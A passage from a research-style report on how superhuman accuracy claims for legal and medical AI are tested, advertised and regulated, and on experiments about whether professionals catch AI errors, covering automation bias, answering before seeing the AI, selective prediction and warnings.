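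Afane and colleagues also tested STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped build, and it scored 83%. The answer key came from US Department of Labor attorneys, who take more than six months to compile these laws, but it had gaps. Of the 181 provisions that STARA reported and the attorneys had not listed, 135 were real, and counting them raised its accuracy to 92%. The researchers could not recheck all the commercial tools' answers. They sampled 47 provisions that Westlaw AI had apparently made up and found that five were real. If that share held throughout, its accuracy would rise only to about 62%.

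Westlaw AI had one disadvantage in the test. It accepts questions of at most 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the background. Lexis+ AI had room for the full question, but its accuracy depended on how many states it searched. On 24 of the questions, accuracy rose from 66% to 83% when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all 50. A lawyer who doubts an answer could check it with little effort by asking again about fewer states.

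### Vendors who stay out of the tests

The Vals AI study was more favourable to AI products. The four in its published results scored between 74% and 78% overall, counting sources and presentation as well as accuracy, while the lawyers scored 69%. But according to LawNext (2025), neither Thomson Reuters nor LexisNexis took part, and vLex withdrew, saying that the test did not suit products built for large firms. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. The published scores may therefore be higher than those of legal AI products as a whole.

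Even a careful reader of the Vals AI study could overestimate the AI products' lead over the lawyers. Vals AI writes that the products beat the lawyers on 75% of questions, by an average of 31 percentage points, and that the lawyers' wins averaged 9 points. Those figures imply an overall lead of about 21 points, but the actual lead was between 5 and 9. The 31-point figure must therefore measure something else, and a vendor who quoted it would exaggerate the difference.

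Vendors can also object that any test is out of date. LexisNexis withdrew from Vals AI's first study on the grounds that it had just upgraded Lexis+ AI, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). The objection is often fair. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of the research, finds that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the tools change fast. Thomson Reuters, for example, launched its own legal AI model in August 2026, after all of these tests (Gillin, *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work*, 2026). So a lawyer who wants to know how reliable the current version is may have only the vendor's claims or their own spot checks to go on.

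### Do professionals believe the claims?

The evidence on this is indirect. Vendors' language reaches lawyers through bodies they have reason to trust. The Law Society of Singapore's *Legal Tech Bulletin 1 of 2026* (2026) lists Lexis+ AI for members as having "verifiable citations that minimise hallucination" and gives no error rate. This wording is more modest than "hallucination-free", but it still reads like a product description, and a busy lawyer might take it as the society's own assessment.

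Some lawyers check AI outputs despite vendors' claims. One public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) had looked up cases cited by the Westlaw and LexisNexis tools and found that they often did not support the points they were cited for. Greg Dickason, chief technology officer at LexisNexis's legal business, worries that users will stop questioning AI the way drivers stopped questioning navigation apps. He made the comparison in Economist Enterprise's *The burden of proof*, an advertisement feature for the company.

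Court cases involving invented citations show that people file AI's work without checking it, but they don't show that advertising persuaded them to. Hicks cites a database of more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide involving material that AI had fabricated. Most of these involve people without lawyers, and Afane and colleagues note that reported incidents have largely come from consumer chatbots, not the research products that vendors advertised as free of hallucinations.

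### DoNotPay and Pieces Technologies

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". It claimed that its AI could draft "ironclad" demand letters and contracts, according to *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The company also claimed it could replace the legal industry with AI, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

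The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its AI performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. The final order, made in early 2025, required the company to pay $193,000 and tell people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the settlement. It also bars the company from claiming without evidence that it can replace any professional service, Gizmodo reports.

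The FTC's order did not require DoNotPay to publish an error rate. When a member of the public asked the agency to require clear warnings that the legal advice might be inaccurate, it declined because the order already required "competent and reliable evidence" for any claim about legal services. That requirement prevents DoNotPay from repeating the claim, but it gives users no new information for deciding whether to trust a particular document. Most of DoNotPay's customers were consumers, who would have had more trouble than lawyers spotting a bad contract.

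The Pieces settlement, also from 2024, requires the company to tell users more. At least four Texas hospitals had used its software, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. If Pieces advertises a metric, it must explain what the metric means and how it calculates it. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that Pieces can instead have an outside auditor substantiate its claims. The metric's definition matters because if "1 per 100,000" counted individual statements and a summary contained 30 of them, up to 30 summaries in every 100,000 could contain a severe error.

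Becker's Hospital Review's *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG* reports that Pieces also agreed to make sure hospital staff know how far they should rely on its products. Of the agreement's terms, this one bears most directly on whether a doctor contests an output, though we have found no evidence of whether it changed what doctors did. Pieces paid nothing under the agreement, which lasts five years. It denies wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that the agreement concerned only its hallucination rate.

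### The rules in late 2026

The FTC still relies on its general power to stop deceptive practices, and expects companies to have evidence before they make a claim. In 2025 it used that power against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency alleged that the model had been trained to classify only academic writing, and was right just 53% of the time on general text. So the FTC can act when a company advertises an accuracy figure for uses it doesn't apply to, at least if someone has measured the accuracy for those uses.

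Curi (2026) first reported, in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, that the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. The FTC is investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) says the subpoenas ask mainly about security incidents and safeguards, but also cover marketing materials and privacy policies. Those materials could include performance claims, though neither report mentions a particular one.

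Medical devices face additional rules. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration enforces a ban on false or misleading device labelling, while the FTC oversees advertising for most devices. Many makers of AI devices bring them to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing product, which is not evidence that they outperform doctors. Some decision-support products are not covered by the device rules if doctors can independently review the basis for their recommendations.

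Article 7 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation is broader as written. It covers advertising as well as labelling, and forbids misleading users about a device's performance, including by suggesting uses outside its stated purpose or omitting a likely risk. A company whose software detects one disease on X-rays would probably break this rule by advertising the software as better than radiologists in general.

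### True figures that mislead

A regulator who doubts a figure can ask how the company calculated it. If the company has no answer, as the FTC alleged of DoNotPay, the case is fairly simple. Alexi's 80% and 71% match the published study, so there is nothing to correct. A regulator calling the comparison deceptive would have to show how lawyers understood it and that this understanding affected their decisions.

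Showing that a claim is deceptive is harder when the audience is professional. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, the FTC judges advertising aimed at a particular group by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. Its example is drug advertising to doctors. A vendor could argue that any competent doctor would ask which humans the product was compared with. Vague praise is even safer for vendors. Thomson Reuters now invites lawyers to "cite with confidence" using "Fiduciary-Grade AI", which contains no figure that anyone could test. Strict enforcement against numerical claims might push more vendors towards such wording and leave professionals knowing less about the product.

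Vendors also have a good reason to publish comparisons with experts. Thomson Reuters argues on its benchmarking page that independent tests let firms "move beyond vendor-speak to hard facts". An accuracy of 80% sounds poor to someone who imagines that lawyers are nearly always right. The dermatologists who rejected most of their AI's correct advice knew its accuracy but not their own profession's. The case for these comparisons is weaker when the vendor can choose which tests to enter. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that Thomson Reuters entered four of the seven tasks in Vals AI's first study and beat the lawyers on all four.

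Alexi's comparison is useful to a lawyer who reads it as an estimate. If we treat 80% and 71% as shares of right answers, the earlier formula implies that the lawyer would be right in about 38% of disagreements. That is often enough to justify reading the cited cases, but not to justify routinely overriding the tool.

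## What should a report of a superhuman result contain, and would it change behaviour?

Before deferring to a system, a professional needs to know whom it beat, on which cases, and what its mistakes look like. Published guidelines already cover most of this, though none of those below covers all of it, and companies often leave parts of it out of their reports. Better reports would mainly help hospitals and law firms choose systems and decide how staff should use them. There is little evidence that they would help anyone spot a wrong output, and in one experiment extra information made people accept more wrong outputs. Changing how people work with a system looks more promising, but every change tested so far has a drawback.

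### Whom did the system beat?

The same AI models can look better or worse than people depending on how researchers test the people. *HumanVQA*, the paper that audited 101 benchmark reports, also describes an experiment with 960 questions about images. People who saw each image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question got 67% right, and 13 of 20 AI models outscored them. People who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81% right, and only six models outscored them. A headline could cite either result, so readers need to know which test the people took.

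The human participants' preparation and tools matter just as much. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose experiments in AI research, has an unusually demanding human baseline. Its researchers recruited 24 people with direct experience of their topics and paid each to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours. At least two people attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted. But participants could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, let its human participants use an AI coding assistant. A programmer who already works with such an assistant would learn more from a comparison with people who also had one.

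*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists what AI companies should report about a human baseline: who the participants were, how the researchers recruited them, how well they scored, how their test differed from the AI's, and what the researchers did to get the participants' best performance. The standard covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but these items apply equally well to medicine and law. It also cites work by Kevin Wei and others, who found that companies sometimes call a model "above human average" without saying how expert the humans were. Wei's group has published its own checklist for human baselines in any field.

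Leaving out the human baseline can make a system look less capable than it is. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three companies' reports with the STREAM standard, which came out after the reports did. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no human scores. When Reed and colleagues added scores from other studies, they found that the model had beaten experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three.

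The format of a test can hide a difference between models. In OpenAI's report on o3, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test with one right answer per question. On a harder version, where a model had to pick out every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Both models are now out of date, but readers of any report still need to know which version of a test the company used.

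### Which cases, and which mistakes?

STARD-AI is the main guideline for reporting studies of how accurately AI diagnoses disease. More than 240 people contributed to it, according to *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025). Researchers who follow it report how they selected patients, how severe the patients' illnesses were, and whether the mix matches the patients on whom doctors will use the system. They also report the uncertainty in each accuracy figure and include a table comparing the system's results with the true diagnoses. Such a table would have made it obvious that Microsoft's journal cases included no healthy patients.

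STARD-AI has no item on a human comparison group, so a study could follow it fully without reporting anything about the doctors whom the system outperformed. It also calls for an analysis of errors only "if undertaken". One research team's completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* lists where the paper covers most of the items on methods and results, but the entries for error analysis and for how the team chose its sample size are blank.

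Readers need the error analysis because averaging gives a harmless mistake and a fatal one the same weight. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) avoids this problem in its comparison of OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 with PhD-level experts, which uses the experts' original results from a 2016 data-analysis competition. It measures the size of the errors and how the model's performance varies when it repeats the same task.

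That variation affects how a professional should check an answer. Suppose a system gets 10 of 100 cases wrong. If it fails on different cases each time, running it twice will expose many of the errors, because the two answers will differ. If it fails on the same 10 cases every time, a second run will repeat the errors and make them look more credible.

A report should also say who or what graded the answers. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, counted papers that introduced or updated tests for language models. Papers covering healthcare rose from 174 in January to August 2024 to 736 in the same months of 2026, and those covering law or public policy rose from 46 to 219. Across all fields, 40% of the 2026 papers used a language model to grade at least some answers, and only 5% used human judges. An AI grader can be reliable, as Microsoft's physicians found when they regraded a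 sample of MAI-DxO's diagnoses, but readers can't know this unless someone has checked. The STREAM standard asks companies to report whether they compared an AI grader with human graders or other AI graders.

### How do people do with the system?

A hospital that buys a diagnostic system will usually have doctors working with it, so it needs to know how well the doctors and the system perform together. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that researchers rely too heavily on contests between AI and people. They propose testing a system alone first, then with simulated users. Because tests with real people are slow and expensive, they would reserve those for systems that are close to release. Simulated users are cheaper, but they probably show less bias and fatigue than real ones, and those are two of the main reasons a doctor might accept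 a wrong answer.

DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting the first small studies of AI with real patients, comes closest to recommending a record of how users contest AI outputs. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues developed it with 151 experts from 18 countries and published it as *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (2022). Under the guideline, researchers should report how often users agreed with the system, when and why they departed from its recommendations, and whether its recommendations changed their minds. They should also list significant errors with their frequency, apparent causes and effects on patients, and describe how users' performance changed with practice.

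The experts made a comparison group optional in the guideline because early studies are usually too small to show whether a system improves care. They left out users' trust because no one has an accepted way to measure it. This omission seems minor, since they already ask researchers to report what users did with the recommendations.

Reviewers have begun to score published studies on how fully they follow the guideline, as in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, but Vasey and colleagues warn that a study can follow it and still be poorly designed. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* argues that researchers should record from the start how clinicians review and override a system's recommendations, not only after establishing its accuracy.

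Developers cannot supply the local accuracy in advance, because it depends on cases that only the hospital or firm has. The hospital or firm can get a useful estimate by checking 200 recent cases. If the system was right in 180 of them, its true local accuracy is probably between about 85% and 93%. That range is narrow enough to rule out 75%, but too wide to distinguish 90% from 87%.

### One claim in counts

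Suppose a company advertises that its AI "diagnoses breathless patients better than emergency doctors". A fuller statement might look like the following, which uses invented figures.

> We tested the system on 1,000 consecutive adults who came to two city hospitals short of breath. Forty emergency physicians diagnosed 25 of these patients each, from the same records, with their usual reference materials but no AI. For every 100 patients, the system's main diagnosis was right for 80 (likely range 77 to 82) and the physician's for 72 (69 to 75). Only the system was right for 17, and only the physician for 9. The system missed a life-threatening condition in 4 of every 100 patients, usually a blood clot, and the physicians did so in 3 of every 100. When physicians saw the system's answer after giving their own, their final diagnosis was right for 79 of every 100. We have not tested the system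 on children or at your hospital, so we recommend checking 200 of your own cases before relying on these figures.

The advertisement and the longer statement both describe the system as more accurate, but only the longer statement includes a physician's chance of being right when they disagree with the system, which is about one in three (9 out of 26). That chance is too low to justify routinely overriding the system, but high enough to justify a scan if the physician suspects a clot, the condition the system most often misses.

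The statement would also help a hospital. In this test, physicians with the system did much better than physicians without it, but no better than the system alone. The hospital should ask how many of the system's four dangerous misses the physicians caught, since catching those may be reason enough to involve physicians. If the hospital's own check found that the system was right for only 74 patients in 100, and its physicians were as accurate as those in the test, they would be right in nearly half of the cases where they disagreed with the system.

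Counts may be easier to understand than percentages, but Lai and Tan's "5 out of 10" wording reduced reliance only on a system with a poor record, so it is a guess that counts would help with a system that has a good one. Few physicians will read a statement this long in the middle of a shift, but the people who choose the system and write the rules for using it are more likely to.

### What the law requires

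The EU's AI Act will make some of these items compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires the company that provides the system to state the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions. Under Article 13, the instructions must also cover the accuracy users can expect, any foreseeable circumstances that could change it and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. A company that knew its system did worse on elderly patients would probably have to tell the hospital.

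Article 14 requires the company to make it possible for the people who oversee the system to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override an output. The article does not mention the opposite mistake of rejecting correct outputs, which was the larger problem among the dermatologists who saw an AI's ratings of skin lesions.

None of these articles requires a company to compare its system with people, or to describe the people if it does. A company could comply with all three and still advertise a better result than doctors who had no reference books, as long as it followed the rules on false advertising. Also, the required information goes to the organization that uses the system, so a hospital could file the instructions away without any doctor reading them.

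These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The list includes systems that help judges research and apply the law, but not the research tools that law firms buy.

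American rules focus on health care. Since January 2025, developers of certified health-record software have had to give users a kind of model card for each predictive tool they supply, a short summary that includes what the tool is for, when not to use it and how well it performed in tests. In December 2025 the US health department proposed dropping the requirement, so hospitals would be wise to ask for the same information in their contracts.

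The Food and Drug Administration has also become less strict about one feature that may encourage deference. In its 2022 guidance on decision-support software, the agency warned that people may be more prone to automation bias when software gives a single answer instead of a list of options, and it treated such software as a medical device. In January 2026 it said it would not enforce the device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is medically appropriate. This could spare doctors from reading pointless alternatives, but it also leaves the software to determine whether any other option is appropriate.

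### Does the information help people catch errors?

Officials in Catalonia use a program called RisCanvi to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials disagree with the program only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The program does not display that 18% figure, so the officials probably don't know it. Displaying it might make them question more of the high ratings, but it would not show which ones to question, and an 18% risk could still be well above average.

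In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) tested whether more information helps people decide when to follow an AI system. They asked 175 adults to tell similar animals apart, such as leopards and jaguars, or to say which of two photographs showed more people. For some questions, participants saw only an AI's recommendation. For others, they could also watch four short videos about the AI's design, its training data, its accuracy on similar questions and its output for the question at hand. In a third condition, they had to watch all four.

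The videos did not help people resist wrong recommendations. Participants who had to watch them followed the AI's recommendations more often than when they saw only the recommendation, by 8 percentage points for crowds and 3.7 for animals, though the difference for animals could be due to chance. Among people who watched the video about accuracy, those who saw a higher figure did not follow the AI more, whereas Yin and colleagues had found that people did respond to the size of the figure. In this study, having any information at all seems to have mattered more.

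| Task | Right without AI | Right after a correct recommendation | Right after a wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 59% | 91% | 22% |
| Crowds | 72% | 90% | 35% |

The choice of questions partly explains what looks like blind trust. The videos reported accuracies from 72% to 93%, which were true for larger sets of similar questions, but Suresh and colleagues picked questions for the experiment so that half the recommendations were wrong. Averaging the last two columns, participants with AI were right 56% of the time on animals and 63% on crowds, worse than they did alone. If the AI had been right 80% of the time, the same behaviour would have given them 77% and 79%, much better than they did alone. Their mistake was to rely on figures that did not apply to the cases in front of them. Professionals run the same risk when a system's local accuracy is lower than its published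 accuracy.

Information about the particular case helped some people. On a few questions, the AI recommended one animal even though it gave both very low and nearly equal probabilities. Participants who did well on a math test tended to reject more of these recommendations after watching the video that showed the probabilities, while those who did badly tended to accept more. Most of these differences were too small to be statistically reliable, but they suggest that a confidence score is useful only to people who know how to read it, and doctors and lawyers vary a good deal in how well they can.

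The participants were not doing their own jobs and earned nothing extra for right answers. We know of no experiment that has given working professionals a model card or similar label and measured whether they then caught more of a system's errors. It is discouraging that the Danish physicians ignored a statement that an AI tool had already used the dipstick result. Jurors did respond to an AI's error rate, but they were judging someone else's decision and had plenty of time to think.

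A modest accuracy figure may make people more careful. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer program's prediction and its accuracy, 68%. They seldom changed their answers. The low figure may have made them cautious, but they had also committed to an answer before seeing the program's.

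### Answering before seeing the system's answer

In earlier studies, people who gave their own answer first seemed less likely to abandon a correct one. Orson Xu and colleagues tested the effect of order directly in a study of nearly 800 people, including members of the public and primary care physicians, who used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university summary of the study, reports that people, even physicians, deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment. Deference was particularly strong when the suggestion came with a written explanation.

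The same summary reports that physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. The order of the answers therefore seems to have affected physicians' deference more clearly than their accuracy. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did, so asking for a first answer may be most useful in training.

Agudo and colleagues found that answering first does not fully protect people from an AI's errors. They asked 150 lay people in Spain to judge from witness statements whether each of three defendants had a high, medium or low probability of guilt. An AI gave the right answer in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. Half the participants saw the AI's answer first. The other half gave their own judgment before seeing the AI's, which they could then confirm or change.

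In the third case, 66% of the people who had not yet seen the AI's answer judged correctly, compared with 37% of those who had. After the first group saw the AI's wrong answer and had to confirm or change their own, only 43% were right, so at least 17 of the 49 people who had been right on their own changed their minds. The difference between that 43% and the other group's 34% at the same step could easily be due to chance.

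Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the AI's answer. Another 58 gave the right answer, and the other 67 chose "medium", which the experiment counted as a mistake. In a hospital, though, a doctor who becomes unsure after disagreeing with a system can order another test, and that may be the right result of the disagreement.

Delaying the AI's answer had a drawback when the AI was right. Only 35% of people who had not yet seen its answers judged both of the first two defendants correctly, compared with 63% of those who had. People who answer first can still accept good advice afterwards, but the dermatologists who rated skin lesions before seeing the AI's ratings rarely did.

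Other experiments that Agudo and colleagues review are more favourable. Green and Chen found that people who estimated a defendant's risk both before and after seeing an algorithm's assessment were more accurate than people who saw the assessment first or not at all. Buçinca and colleagues asked people to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. When the AI was wrong, people who had answered first did better than those who had not.

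Giving a first answer also takes time, so a hospital might require it only where a missed error would be serious, or for a random sample of cases. Even a sample of recorded first answers would also show how often only the doctor is right and how often only the system is right at that hospital, which a doctor needs to know when the two disagree. Some doctors might resist the record because a lawyer could use it to show that they had abandoned a correct diagnosis.

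### Withholding doubtful predictions

A system could also withhold a prediction when it is likely to be wrong and leave the decision to the professional, which is called selective prediction. Researchers have usually assumed that a doctor who gets no prediction will do as well as a doctor who has no AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients.

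The clinicians read about patients with severe breathing problems and decided whether to treat each one for pneumonia, heart failure or a chronic lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One randomly chosen group saw all the AI's predictions. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each wrong prediction.

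These results cover only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was wrong, plus a few correct ones that it withheld by mistake.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed almost all the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues warn that missing a treatment may be the worse mistake for these patients. They suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The predictions that remained on the screen may also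 have drawn attention away from the missing ones.

Withholding wrong predictions was still better than showing them. Clinicians missed about as many needed treatments either way, but gave far fewer unneeded ones when they saw no prediction. The comparison with no AI is also less certain than it looks in the table. The difference in overall accuracy between 62% and 55% was not statistically significant, and clinicians always saw the no-AI patients first, so tiredness could account for some of the later mistakes.

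However, the experiment gave selective prediction an advantage that no real system has. Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so the AI never showed a wrong one. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, so it would show some errors and withhold more correct predictions that could have helped clinicians.

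Experience or training might reduce the harm. Among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work, the share of needed treatments they missed was 13 percentage points higher when the AI withheld its prediction than when they had no AI. Among those who had used one, it was 2 points higher. But the experienced group also included more physicians and more older people, and the study was too small for a reliable comparison. A simple next step would be to test a clearer message, such as "not assessed: this patient may still have pneumonia".

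### Warnings and nudges

Xu thinks a good health AI should sometimes be able to tell people, "You should not rely heavily on this answer." A warning on every answer would not help a doctor tell wrong answers from right ones, and could make the doctor reject more of both.

Suppose a system is wrong in 10 of 100 yes-or-no decisions, and a professional overrides 5 of the wrong outputs and 3 of the 90 correct ones. After a general warning, the professional overrides 7 of the wrong outputs and 9 of the correct ones. The warning prevents two errors and causes six. It is worthwhile only if each error it prevents would have done more than three times as much harm as each error it causes.

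A warning on particular outputs could work better, but only if the system can tell which ones are doubtful. In Suresh and colleagues' experiment, participants rejected more of the wrong recommendations when the image was blurred or the AI's probabilities were unusually low. On the animal questions, they rejected 28% of the wrong recommendations with these signs and 15% of those without. None of the correct recommendations had these signs, so the experiment can't show how many correct recommendations people would have rejected because of them.

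In 2026, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, whose earlier trial found that flawed AI advice misled physicians with AI training, registered a trial of two "nudges". Physicians see a language model's average accuracy on standard medical tests, and then a signal of how much confidence to place in its answer to each case. This is one of the few trials to give physicians a benchmark result and measure what they do next. But because physicians get both nudges together, it will be hard to separate the effect of the benchmark result from that of the signals.

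The instructions in a warning may matter as much as its timing. In the example above, the warning led the professional to contest eight more outputs, which did harm because each contest was an override. Suppose instead that the lawyer from the earlier contract example responds to the warning by spending 10 minutes checking each of those eight outputs. A check finds half of the errors, so the eight checks would take 80 minutes and catch, on average, one of the two errors among them, saving 400 minutes of later work. None of the six correct outputs would be lost, as long as the lawyer recognized them as correct after checking.
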